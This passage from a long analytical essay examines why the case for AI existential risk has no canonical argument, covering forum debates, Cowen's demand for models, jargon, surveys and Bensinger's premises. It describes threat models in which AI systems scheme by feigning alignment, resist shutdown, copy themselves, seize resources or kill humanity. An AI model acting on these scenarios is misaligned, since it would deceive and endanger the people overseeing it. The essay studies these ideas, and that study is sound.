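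Some critics still go back to the earliest formal version. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the paperclip example and the orthogonality thesis, citing Bostrom's work of 2012 and 2014. It argues that the scenario is unrealistic because intelligence and values evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Orthogonality is a fair target because proponents have not abandoned it. But the thesis is about what is possible in principle, so a claim about how intelligence evolved in animals doesn't refute it. Nor does that claim answer Christiano's worry that training might favour systems that seek influence.

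### Barnett's search for something to rebut

In December 2023 Matthew Barnett asked the EA Forum which text he should criticize. He knew the forums well and agreed with proponents that AI would eventually become far more capable than people and would probably pursue goals of its own. But he disagreed with many other parts of their case, doubting, for instance, that AI systems would join together against humanity, that developers would get only one chance to align them, and that society would head into a catastrophe without paying attention to the risk. He couldn't tell which of these disagreements people thought mattered most, because the answer varied by audience.

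Barnett wanted to quote and answer one article that argued carefully and comprehensively that the probability of a catastrophe this century was above 10 percent. He first thought of Carlsmith's report, but it had originally put the risk at only 5 percent by 2070. Carlsmith had since raised the figure, and Barnett did not know whether new arguments had persuaded him or he had come to find the old ones stronger. A rebuttal of the report might therefore miss whatever was now convincing people.

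He got a dozen answers. One person expected the search to disappoint him, because people disagreed too much about what would go wrong for there to be a shared perspective. This person suggested debating one or two individuals instead, and passed on a classification by Ngo that sorts alignment researchers into five clusters. Other people suggested:

- a collected edition of blog posts by Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy
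- an overview of catastrophic risks by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues
- a forum list of the main sources of AI risk
- Yudkowsky's *List of Lethalities*, which the person recommending it admitted "isn't structured as a strict argument"

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought no single article was both up to date and reasonable. He offered some posts that were representative but not comprehensive, and said nobody had yet completed a full, updated case, though somebody might in the next few years.

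One of his suggestions was Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Barnett objected to the title alone, because people would almost certainly take specific countermeasures. Greenblatt accepted that this was a reasonable description of the post and sketched another argument in a comment. Its first step is that powerful AI systems are fairly likely to scheme, meaning they will pretend to be aligned while working towards other goals, and developers will not be able to train this out of them without catching them in the act. The second step is that such systems will be able to take over, and will succeed, before safety techniques are good enough to remove the scheming. Greenblatt said that neither step was trivial, and that his organisation might soon publish posts that indirectly supported the second.

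A critic looking for the argument had thus received a new two-step argument in a comment, and the defence of one of the steps was still to come. The argument also covered only one of several routes to catastrophe that Greenblatt had in mind.

Barnett then got into a long exchange with another person about how bad an AI takeover would be. He put rough numbers on the alternatives. If aligned AI arriving tomorrow counted as 100 percent of the possible value, aligned AI in a hundred years might be worth 50 percent and unaligned AI tomorrow 15 percent. The other person had already put the value of a future under AI systems that had seized control at between 10 and 30 percent, and eventually concluded that the two had probably been talking past each other and might have only minor quantitative disagreements. They would have avoided much of this exchange if they had been discussing a text that defined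 "catastrophe" at the start.

Barnett eventually leaned towards answering two of the posts Greenblatt had recommended, because researchers still seemed comfortable endorsing them. He disagreed more strongly with the *List of Lethalities* but decided against answering it because Yudkowsky's views had already attracted plenty of criticism. He was not sure he would write the critique at all.

Barnett's experience supports the complaint that critics had no text to answer better than Müller and Cannon's does, because he was an insider and was willing to read whatever people gave him. It doesn't support the complaint about academic credit, since he was happy to answer forum posts without it. The answers he got could also have causes other than forum publishing, such as disagreement among proponents, which would remain if they all published in journals. One participant was more hopeful, and thought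 that if Carlsmith wrote a new version of the report, a large group might accept it as a basic statement of their case. On that view, Barnett lacked such a statement because nobody had yet written it.

### Three different things to ask for

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the most widely discussed demand for a text. In April 2023, on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal that used some kind of formal model to show that the risk was fairly high. He had asked GPT-4, which could not name a canonical paper, and several "people who ought to know", one of whom replied "zero". He had also looked at Carlsmith's report and two other papers, but in his view none came close. He added that if the journals were unfair, proponents could publish the rejected paper with the referees' reports and let everyone judge.

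The following month, on the podcast EconTalk, he went further. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that after some twenty years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". People who worry about epidemics or the climate, he said, have models that a sceptic can inspect and compare with data, while people who worry about AI write very long pieces online that pile up arguments and make readers anxious. The episode description that Cowen posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* puts the point more mildly: the worriers "need to make a more convincing case".

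Cowen asked for peer review and a mathematical model, while Dung and Barnett mainly wanted explicit premises. A text can have any one of these without the others, and a forum post can have at least one of them.

A critic who wanted explicit premises could turn to Carlsmith's report, or to Chalmers's 2010 paper for the part of the argument for AI risk that ends with superintelligence. One LessWrong user, looking for versions of the argument to suit different kinds of academic, said you could show Carlsmith's report to an analytic philosopher and ask which premise they deny.

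A mathematical model lets a critic change an assumption and see how the result changes. In a model of an epidemic, someone who thinks that each patient infects two people rather than three can enter the lower number and see the curve flatten. LessWrong users were surprised that Cowen had not mentioned existing models. They named Cotra's *Bio Anchors*, which forecasts when there will be enough computing power to train transformative AI, along with work by Tom Davidson and David Roodman, and earlier models of automation by Hanson. But another user pointed out that these models do not get as far as "and then the AI kills you". They forecast when AI will transform the economy, or how fast, and Cowen might accept all of that without expecting a disaster. The reply was that simple game theory covers the rest, since a very capable agent with the wrong goals would have reason to remove people who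 got in its way. Sceptics dispute this step, and expressing it mathematically does not make it more likely.

One person sent Cowen a small model they had built, in which alignment improves at first and then falls sharply once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. According to the builder, Cowen agreed that the model was cool but not actual evidence. It shows what would follow if deception overtook oversight, but critics want to know whether that will happen.

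Others thought Cowen was asking for the wrong tool. One asked how anybody ten million years ago could have modelled the threat that chimpanzees' descendants would pose to ground sloths' descendants. The two lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. A forecaster would have had to speculate about the invention of weapons. Another compared the problem to a war over Taiwan, for which governments consult experts and run war games. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, published a response from Ngo, who agreed that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to write formal papers but doubted that a model would help much. Ngo wanted to show it was a credible scientific hypothesis that AI systems might seek power against people's wishes. Anyone who found the hypothesis credible would probably want more research, whether they put the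 probability at 10 percent or 90.

These replies are good reasons not to expect a model of the whole case, but a model of one premise could still be useful. A commenter offered $300 for a model of how an AI's abilities would grow as it put more resources into improving itself, and gave two examples to explain why. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines dig up the material for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, a program that turns code into software, can also recompile itself repeatedly with better settings, but it improves only a little each time and nothing dramatic happens. Both improve themselves, but the returns differ. Chalmers had already put this part of the case in mathematical form in 2010 with his example of shrinking gains, so a critic could have demanded evidence about the size of the returns.

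Economists have since begun to model catastrophe. One such paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and a colleague, deals with scenarios of existential risk and economic growth. Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster growth, discussed it in *The economics of AI apocalypse* and took it as a reminder that some people who worry about AI would like to stop its development altogether.

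In 2023, Ngo knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk, an article in *AI Magazine* by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. They argue that a sufficiently advanced AI would interfere with the process that supplies its rewards. Ngo's own paper was then under review at a machine-learning conference. Dung's later article was peer-reviewed and explicitly stated the five premises of its own argument, but it did not include a model.

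Peer review is the only one of the three that a forum cannot supply, so the complaint about academic credit holds up well. The complaint about vagueness concerns how people write, which forums may influence but do not determine.

Explicit premises and peer review do not guarantee that proponents will accept an argument as a statement of their view. Müller and Cannon's argument had both, but the people it was supposed to represent did not recognise it as theirs.

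### The sceptics' arguments are informal too

Sceptics of AI risk seem to have produced less careful texts than those who warn of it, even though most sceptics have never depended on LessWrong. This counts against blaming forum publishing for the poor state of the debate. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that academics had published extensive analyses of the danger, while the case against worrying about it appeared mostly in interviews, opinion pieces, blogs and social media. They named Müller and Cannon as an exception, but found hardly any other scholarly work that developed the sceptical position rigorously.

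They therefore had to reconstruct the sceptics' arguments, as Müller and Cannon had done for the proponents. One of the three arguments is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. In their version, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets AI companies steer public debate towards the future, and draws politicians towards laws about hypothetical systems. A further premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

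Once the premises are written out, weak points are easy to find. Swoboda and colleagues grant that investment in generative AI rose steeply, but see no evidence that talk of extinction caused it. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush of development then made more people worry. Even if the talk did bring in money, some of it could go towards fixing present harms.

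Dung's point about incentives can explain part of this imbalance. If academics get no credit for answering forum posts, those who disagree may prefer to give an interview, which takes an afternoon. But by 2025 sceptics had Bostrom's book, Carlsmith's report and a growing number of papers to answer, and most were still replying in the press. Many of them also think the subject is a distraction that gets too much attention, so they are unlikely to spend a year examining its premises.

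The reconstructions of the sceptics' case have the same weakness as Müller and Cannon's. Swoboda and colleagues say they are less concerned with matching what any particular critic meant, and they do not attribute the premises to the people they quote. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who has called the fear of extinction a diversion, could read their version of the distraction argument and reply that she never made it.

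## Specialist vocabulary and unwritten knowledge as barriers to outsiders

A critic who has found the right text may still be unable to follow it, because much of the writing about AI risk is for people who have already read a lot of it. It uses some words that outsiders don't know and gives some familiar words a special sense. Some steps in the reasoning are also missing, because insiders supply them from memory.

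Unfamiliar terms do the least harm. They won't mislead readers, who can tell when they don't know a term and look it up. An example is "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had more time to reflect. Ten such terms on a page may still drive readers away.

A familiar word used in a special sense can mislead readers because they see no reason to look it up. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A reader who takes the word to include good sense may object that a truly intelligent machine would not devote itself to paperclips, but that objection doesn't address Bostrom's claim. Müller and Cannon's reconstruction failed because of the same word.

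"Goal" and "optimisation" cause similar trouble. In ordinary speech a goal is something a person has in mind, but writers on AI risk often mean only the outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about. For example, the best way to predict a chess program's moves is to treat it as aiming at checkmate, even though it has no desire to win. To a machine-learning engineer, optimisation means adjusting the numbers inside a model so that it makes fewer errors, but in writing about AI risk it often means steering the world towards some outcome. An engineer who reads that optimisation is dangerous may reasonably take this as a claim about their everyday work.

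Insiders make these mistakes too. Alex Turner wrote a doctoral thesis on why AI systems might seek power, yet his post *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* treated the "reward" that a system receives in training as a statement of its goal. He later put a warning at the top of the post, and he now considers that view a serious misconception, because a reward mostly determines how much each training example changes the system.

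Missing steps are the hardest barrier to notice, since every word may be ordinary. For example, someone might write, "This system is trying to make paperclips, so it will resist shutdown." The second half follows only if the system chooses actions by predicting their consequences, understands that people could switch it off, has some way of stopping them that is worth using, and was not successfully designed to accept shutdown. People who have gone through these conditions many times may read the sentence as complete. Some of what they add is tacit knowledge, which members of a group rely on but have not written down, and the rest is written down elsewhere.

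### Links and the steps they replace

Forum authors can link to an earlier thread instead of explaining everything again, which Tomasik (2012), in *Why I Prefer Public Conversations*, counts among the main advantages of public discussion. This works well for readers who know the thread, but a newcomer has to open it, guess which of its claims the author is relying on, and often follow further links. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* page, for example, links to two Arbital pages, the orthogonality thesis, Cox's theorem (a result about the foundations of probability), "Unfriendly AI", "Oracle AI" and several other topics, without suggesting a reading order.

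A writer who links to an earlier post can also drop its qualifications. If the earlier post argued that something holds in most cases under certain conditions, the new post may state the claim without these limits, and only readers who follow the link will find them. Academic citations have the same weakness, since a philosopher can put "Bostrom 2012" in brackets and leave the reader to find the argument.

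### From "drives" to "instrumental convergence"

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with different final goals would have reason to seek the same means. It shows how a step in an argument can go missing even though people have written about it at length. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which he posted online in November 2007 and published in the proceedings of an AGI conference in February 2008. He wanted to make the argument as directly as possible. He called the shared aims "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will have "unless explicitly counteracted".

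He also gave the argument as a ten-minute talk, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), has nearly every step:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is.
2. A powerful enough system can change its own software. Improvements help with everything it does afterwards, so it has a strong reason to make them.
3. A careless change could alter its goals, which would be very bad by its present standards. It will therefore work out exactly what its goals are before it changes anything.
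4. It will remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because they waste resources, and will end up behaving like the rational agent of economic theory.
5. Such an agent will protect its goals and itself, and will acquire resources.

Omohundro explains the fourth step with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller keeps paying to move to a preferred city but never ends up better off. A system that inspects its own design would find such circular preferences and remove them if doing so took few resources. He explains the last step with a chess robot, which would try to prevent anyone from switching it off because it can't play chess when it is off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself.

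In 2012, in the refereed journal *Minds and Machines*, Bostrom replaced the word "drive" because he thought it suggested a psychological urge that an agent might resist by willpower. Most people have good reason to file their tax returns, but people don't usually call that a drive. He instead defined the idea in terms of means that would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue.

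Part of the argument changed along with the name. Omohundro expected self-improvement to turn almost any system into a rational economic agent. Bostrom saw no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs, since inconsistencies may do it little harm if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. He argued for each shared aim separately. For example, an agent that survives can continue working toward its goal, and one that keeps its present goal is more likely to achieve it.

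Bostrom attached conditions to these claims. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence of its own. His strongest conclusion, that a system would acquire resources without limit, concerns a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand using few resources. Where there are competitors of similar power, he wrote, strategic considerations might greatly change this conclusion in ways nobody yet fully understood. Christiano and some other proponents expect gradual progress, with many systems of similar ability, and Bostrom was much less sure of the result in that case.

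The two vocabularies soon merged. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote of "instrumental subgoals" and explained that he called them drives because so many systems would have them. A reader who sees both authors cited for the same thesis could easily miss that they argued for it differently.

The fullest explanation written for forum readers is on Arbital, the encyclopedia that Yudkowsky and Andreev built. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* adds several conditions. The system must choose actions for their consequences and understand enough about itself to see, for instance, that it achieves more when it runs on more computers. Someone who claims that most goals give a system reason to seize resources must also show that no other strategy would serve those goals better, not just that seizing resources is better than doing nothing. For example, a $20,000 plane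 ticket will get you to San Francisco, but buying a $400 ticket is a better plan.

The entry also warns that claims of instrumental convergence "are not futurological predictions". The claims describe what most imaginable agents would do by default, and leave open whether engineers will try to build an exception and succeed.

Later writers often leave these conditions out. The EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* entry, last edited in July 2025, lists self-preservation, goal preservation and resource acquisition as goals towards which "all intelligent agents would converge", where Bostrom wrote "many". Yudkowsky's list of lethalities, *AGI Ruin*, is for readers who already know what instrumental convergence is "and why" it is true, although a later version on MIRI's website includes a short explanation. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is more careful,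 making the difficulty of avoiding these pressures an explicit premise and quoting Bostrom. But in the wording it quotes, which also appears in the summary of his 2012 article, such agents "will pursue" similar means, while in the full definition, many are only likely to.

### The step that went missing

Turner found that people who use the term "instrumental convergence" fluently may mean two different things by it. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* he quotes Zack M. Davis, who called it a fact about "the space of possible plans" and not about AI psychology. Turner traces the idea to a 2023 post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Bensinger imagined picking a plan at random from all those that would achieve some very ambitious technological goal, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer. He argued that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because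 most plans that succeed at something so hard are dangerous.

Bostrom's thesis is about most goals, whereas Bensinger's is about most successful plans for one goal. Turner calls Bensinger's thesis "success-conditioned convergence" and admits that he took a while to see the difference. Neither thesis covers how an AI would choose among plans. A system strongly averse to lying might reject a promising but dishonest plan and keep looking. Safe plans may be rarer or less likely to work, in which case a careful system would fail more often. Whether it accepts those failures depends on how it makes decisions.

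A commenter replied that the number of dangerous plans could still explain most of what happens. If an open door connects two equal containers of gas, whoever closes it will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55 percent of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements are that uneven. Somebody could in principle do it by tracking every particle and moving the door at the right moments, but this hardly affects the explanation. The commenter was not sure that AI is like the gas, but thought Turner had not shown otherwise. The disagreement is clear, but a newcomer who read only that instrumental convergence is a fact about plans would not know it existed.

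The missing step runs from "power would be useful for most goals" to "the systems that companies build will choose to seek it". To recover it, an outsider could start with Omohundro's paper, Bostrom's article and the Arbital entry, then read the attempts to prove parts of the thesis mathematically. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* lists four, published between 2015 and 2023, and examines what they imply about the danger from AI. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. Another refereed paper, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, disputes the claim that a rational agent will try to preserve its goals, arguing that changing a goal is not the same as failing to take the means to it. The reader would still need an account of how training gives a system goals.

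Much of this reading is in journals and conference proceedings, and Bostrom's definition has been in a journal since 2012, so forum publishing did not hide the thesis from academics. But the journal version still has a gap, because the definition moves from "useful" to "likely to be pursued" in a single sentence. The forums may have made this gap easier to overlook, because authors there were writing mainly for people who already accepted the thesis and had little reason to ask how the second claim follows from the first.

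Reading the original does not always persuade people either. In 2018 a blogger for Responsible Intelligent Systems, a Utrecht University project, found Omohundro's paper through a Vox article, read it, and still thought the worry was misguided. The blogger described the paper as being about AIs "of the kind we already have", but Omohundro's summary is about sufficiently advanced systems, so they may have disagreed partly because they had different machines in mind.

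### Discussion in private documents

Outsiders can find old posts with enough searching, but they can't read private drafts. Wei Dai asked on LessWrong why so much discussion of AI safety took place in private Google Docs. When he was invited to comment on a draft, he often saw ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post received, some from people who almost never wrote in public. Many of these comments were not reflected in the published version, because the author disagreed with them or had no room.

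People gave several explanations for why researchers comment in shared documents rather than publicly. Some researchers represent an organisation and don't want an offhand remark on the record. In a shared document, people can comment on the exact line they have in mind, and an invitation makes them feel that the author wants their help. One person said that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long, which often removed the motivation to write it. Another suggested that people speak more freely when nobody can vote their comments down.

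A member of the LessWrong team said that public remarks attract critics who miss the point. Their criticism may look reasonable to an onlooker, but the author has already had the same conversation ten times and doesn't feel like explaining the arguments again. Outsiders are especially likely to raise such objections because they weren't there for the earlier conversations. The author's silence is understandable, but it leaves the next outsider without an answer too.

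One writer defended sharing drafts privately as a sensible division of labour, in which a few well-chosen critics improve an early draft and the author then puts their reputation behind the finished version. Academics similarly send drafts to colleagues, and journals usually keep referees' reports confidential. But the writer acknowledged that people who would benefit from such a network may be unable to get into one. Even Dai, who was hardly an outsider, had found a couple of important unpublished drafts only by accident. He also worried that if he made a poor comment on a draft, nobody would invite him again.

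Private drafting can hinder the public discussion that follows. Dai felt discouraged from commenting on Adamczewski's analysis because it seemed to have come out of a private document. Some of its open questions seemed to him to have fairly obvious answers, but he couldn't tell whether nobody had suggested them or the author had heard them and found them inadequate. A critic who spots a gap in a published argument faces the same uncertainty, and may spend weeks on an objection that people answered privately years ago.

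Private records are also easy to lose. In September 2019, several researchers, including Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, debated instrumental convergence in public. Turner thought the debate was so confused that it might disorient a newcomer, and went through it line by line in a Google Doc. His public review gives his verdict, but most of his detailed reasoning was in the document. He lost access to his university account in 2022, and in 2024 he added a note that the document seemed to be gone.

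*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts to find out which basic views the field agreed on, because the literature could not settle the question. It reports that many views have never been written down and are passed on in conversation, for instance over lunch at an AI company or in a shared office. Outsiders can't learn these views by reading.

### What surveys of outsiders found

If vocabulary is a serious barrier, people who know the terms should judge the case differently from people who don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a survey. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at a major conference. The 111 who responded were mainly academics, and about one in ten worked on AI safety. They rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from machine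 learning, then said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

In the survey's detailed results, 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but Field's summary says that only 21 percent "had heard of" it. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little. So more than a third knew at least something about it, and the share who had heard of it must be higher. More respondents, 47 percent, knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

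Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity would account for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Among those who knew the term, 29 percent expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and a colleague, goes further, citing the survey as showing that disagreement "follows partly from" differences in exposure. The correlation can't establish this, because concern could produce familiarity. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers also both know the terms and worry about AI, so even a few of them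 could produce a modest correlation in a sample of this size.

One result suggests that people can have an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence," but 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages: Russell's summary of the worry about alignment, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and Field found no significant effect. Only 87 people reached the experiment, about 22 per passage, and the passages took less than five minutes to read. The experiment compared kinds of argument and taught no vocabulary, so it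 didn't test whether learning the terms would change opinions.

In December 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns posted *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, which describes a pilot study of how machine-learning researchers responded to longer introductions to AI safety. The study had about 28 participants, chosen at random from researchers with 2021 papers at three leading conferences. They all went through the same eight pieces in the same order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

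The participants liked short posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt most, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, another machine-learning researcher. Cotra came second to last and Carlsmith last. Several people consider Carlsmith's report the clearest statement of the case, but the participants saw a 37-minute talk instead. They asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk. Dung and Barnett wanted explicit premises, but the participants seem to have wanted something else, so a canonical argument that satisfied philosophers might not satisfy engineers.

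The study can't separate the effect of wording from that of content. Readers of the LessWrong version pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so people may have liked them because there was less to disagree with. The participants also knew who had written each piece and may have trusted authors from their own field. Gates and Burns did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The differences near the top were also small. Steinhardt's average liking score was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, and a reader calculated that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 29 percent of the time if the two were equally popular.

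Field's survey shows that unfamiliarity and scepticism tend to occur together, and the pilot study shows that machine-learning researchers prefer some introductions to others. Neither study shows that vocabulary causes disagreement.

### Jargon elsewhere

Every research field has jargon, and critics of AI safety's jargon use plenty themselves. In Field's sample, 43 percent had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", a standard idea in machine learning. The safety researchers knew less about such terms than their colleagues did. Technical terms save time, and good ones can prevent misunderstanding, which is why Bostrom replaced "drive".

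Established fields differ in that they also have textbooks and review articles. A student who can't follow a research paper in physics can turn to a textbook that introduces the terms in order, includes the steps that researchers skip, and has exercises to test the student's understanding. New editions remove ideas that the field has abandoned. Review articles compare rival definitions and show readers from neighbouring fields which results have held up. Physicists rely on tacit knowledge too, but teachers and textbook authors have to put much of it into words for people who don't share it.

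A forum post can do any of this, and the Arbital entry does much of it, but nobody has to write such a post or keep it up to date. LessWrong republished the entry in 2025, so a Social Science Research Council database now lists it as Yudkowsky (2025), *Instrumental Convergence*, although the text still describes what machine-learning systems could do "as of 2016".

Alignment research has review articles, and Field took the survey's safety terms from two of them. But a review of technical work can define instrumental convergence without explaining how much of the case for AI risk depends on it. Anyone writing a textbook chapter on the case itself would have to pick either Bostrom's meaning or Bensinger's, and then explain why a system that could gain power would choose to.

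## The view that the case does not reduce to one argument

In 2023 David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether "the argument for AGI ruin" had a canonical source, preferably "laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". "AGI ruin" is Yudkowsky's name for AGI killing everyone. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* as a reply, and quotes the request at the top. But Yudkowsky had already answered Chalmers, and after more than two decades of writing on the subject he would have known of a suitable text if one existed.

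In *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, Jonathan Erhardt (2023) describes an exchange in which Yudkowsky pointed to lists of relevant considerations. Chalmers wrote that he was "still unclear on how it all fits together into an argument" and saw "no clear central chain of reasoning". He eventually suggested his own formulation. Erhardt thought the two had partly talked past each other, because Chalmers kept asking for the argument's structure while Yudkowsky kept supplying content.

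Perhaps Yudkowsky had no structure to offer because the case isn't a single argument. If so, journals would have been no better than LessWrong at producing a canonical version. Proponents have given two reasons to think the case is more than one argument, one about their readers and one about their own beliefs.

### Readers with different objections

Yudkowsky wrote at the start of *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he had tried several times to write a well-organised list of reasons why AGI would kill everyone. He had failed because readers have different ideas about how humanity might survive, and each wants their own idea answered first. Some get loudly upset when he starts somewhere else. He gave up and published what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants", because the alternative was to publish nothing.

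The list has more than forty numbered points and a fairly precise conclusion. Yudkowsky would settle for an AGI that performs some world-changing task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people, and he thinks current methods are not on course to achieve even that. It is harder to see how the points lead to this conclusion. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, whose author puts the risk at between 2 and 20 percent, criticizes Yudkowsky for not trying to turn the list into "a single logical argument".

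Yudkowsky's list as a whole does not reduce to one argument, but several of its early points build on one another. A weak AI is safe, but it does nothing to stop other people from building a dangerous one. Stopping them would take an AI so powerful that it could also kill everyone. Its developers can only train it under safe conditions, so its good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous conditions the first time. Yudkowsky thinks they also have to hurry, because he expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

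A patient reader can assemble this chain from points 3 to 7 and point 10, and an editor could have done the same. No order of presentation pleases everyone, because readers have different objections. But a book can give each objection its own chapter, so readers can start with the one that bothers them.

### Bensinger's five premises

Bensinger writes that people who expect ruin got there by "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence" rather than by a crisp deductive argument. They started with some estimate of the danger and raised it as they learned more. The observations that mattered most differ from person to person and can be hard to describe accurately. Any argument with premises and a conclusion is therefore artificial, as he acknowledges in the title of his post.

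He wrote one anyway, to organise the discussion. It is about "STEM-level AGI", an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. In shortened wording:

1. A STEM-level AGI that understands its situation, and does not value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill all humans if it can.
2. STEM-level AGI will not value human survival for its own sake.
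3. Early STEM-level AGIs will be capable enough to understand their situation and to kill all humans if they want to.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination very probably won't come first, then premises 1 to 3 make it very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill all humans.
5. Such breakthroughs very probably won't come first.
6. Therefore, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.

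"Early" usually means within five years of a developer correctly recognising that it could build such a system within a year. Each of the first three premises holds only "as a strong default" and if there are no breakthroughs.

Premise 1 goes beyond the instrumental convergence thesis. It requires that most goals give an AI reason to kill everyone when it gets the chance, as well as reason to seek resources. Bensinger argues that they do, because humans are potential threats and use resources that the AI could put to other purposes. The premise covers careful developers as well as reckless ones. Bensinger thinks that careful developers would need their AGI for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to prevent anyone else's AGI from destroying the world, and that nobody knows how to keep such a capable system from adopting dangerous strategies.

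In premise 2, Bensinger expects an AI to lack human values unless somebody deliberately puts them in. He considers it close to impossible to put all of them into one of the first systems. Developers might aim for just enough morality to prevent a disaster, but he expects them to fail at that too without a breakthrough.

Premise 3 combines a claim about technology with a claim about how it spreads: some developers will be able to build dangerously capable systems, many others will soon catch up, and at least one of them will be careless. Bensinger points out that other groups didn't need ten years to match GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

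A critic could accept three strong defaults but reject premise 4, denying that together they make anything "very likely". If "very likely" means 90 percent, each default must hold with a probability of about 97 percent, given the ones before it. Bensinger replies that he could define a strong default as one strong enough to make premise 4 true. This would secure premise 4 but make premises 1 to 3 harder to defend.

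Premise 5 is a forecast about research and politics. Bensinger says it is stronger than the conclusion requires, since a breakthrough could still be too small to prevent the catastrophe.

An argument that matches nobody's actual reasons can evidently still help people find out where they disagree. Commenters immediately disputed specific points. One asked whether "human" reasoning meant that of an individual or of all humanity, and Bensinger suggested a productive scientist, perhaps in the top 5 percent of Americans with science doctorates. Another thought premise 1 was overstated, because an AI that depends on human industry would want people gone only if it was confident that it could replace everything they do for it. The same commenter objected that premise 3 conflates understanding one's situation with being able to kill everyone, which are very different abilities.

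However, Bensinger published the post without waiting for his colleagues and warned that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI might not endorse it.

### Where the first premise leads

Chalmers had also asked for canonical defences of the premises, especially the first, second and fifth, and would have accepted ones that were canonical only at MIRI. Bensinger doubted that any premise had a single such source, but he collected what he could. For the first premise, he divides the reading among three claims:

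| Claim | Where Bensinger sends the reader |
|---|---|
| STEM-level AGI will pursue goals | Arbital pages, essays, an earlier post of his own, and two written dialogues between Ngo and Yudkowsky |
| Most goals favour killing everyone | A chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Arbital pages, a technical paper and a tweet by Yudkowsky |
| Even careful developers will struggle to prevent this | *AGI Ruin*, a talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, Arbital pages, a forum post and one of the dialogues |

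Bostrom's chapter went through a publisher, while Bensinger calls much of Arbital's alignment material relatively unedited or incomplete. Readers of the dialogues have to separate what Yudkowsky asserts from what Ngo concedes. Together, these sources support only the first of five premises.

Bensinger knew of no good resource that fully captured MIRI's reasons for expecting an AGI to pursue goals. A commenter knew of none either, and called this the missing step. According to Bensinger, MIRI had also never written a canonical account of why STEM-level AGI would be very powerful, a detailed account of pivotal acts, or a central argument for premise 5.

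These gaps are a problem for the view that the case is too varied to write down. The variety of evidence may explain why nobody can deduce the conclusion from five premises, but it doesn't explain why nobody had written up the reasons for one of those premises. "AGI will pursue goals" is a single claim, and Bensinger lists half a dozen arguments for it in a few paragraphs. He does give a good reason for the gap at premise 5. People at MIRI would rather change the world's response to AI than describe it, and if things go well the response should be "a moving target", so a stable text about it would soon be out of date.

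### Versions for philosophers

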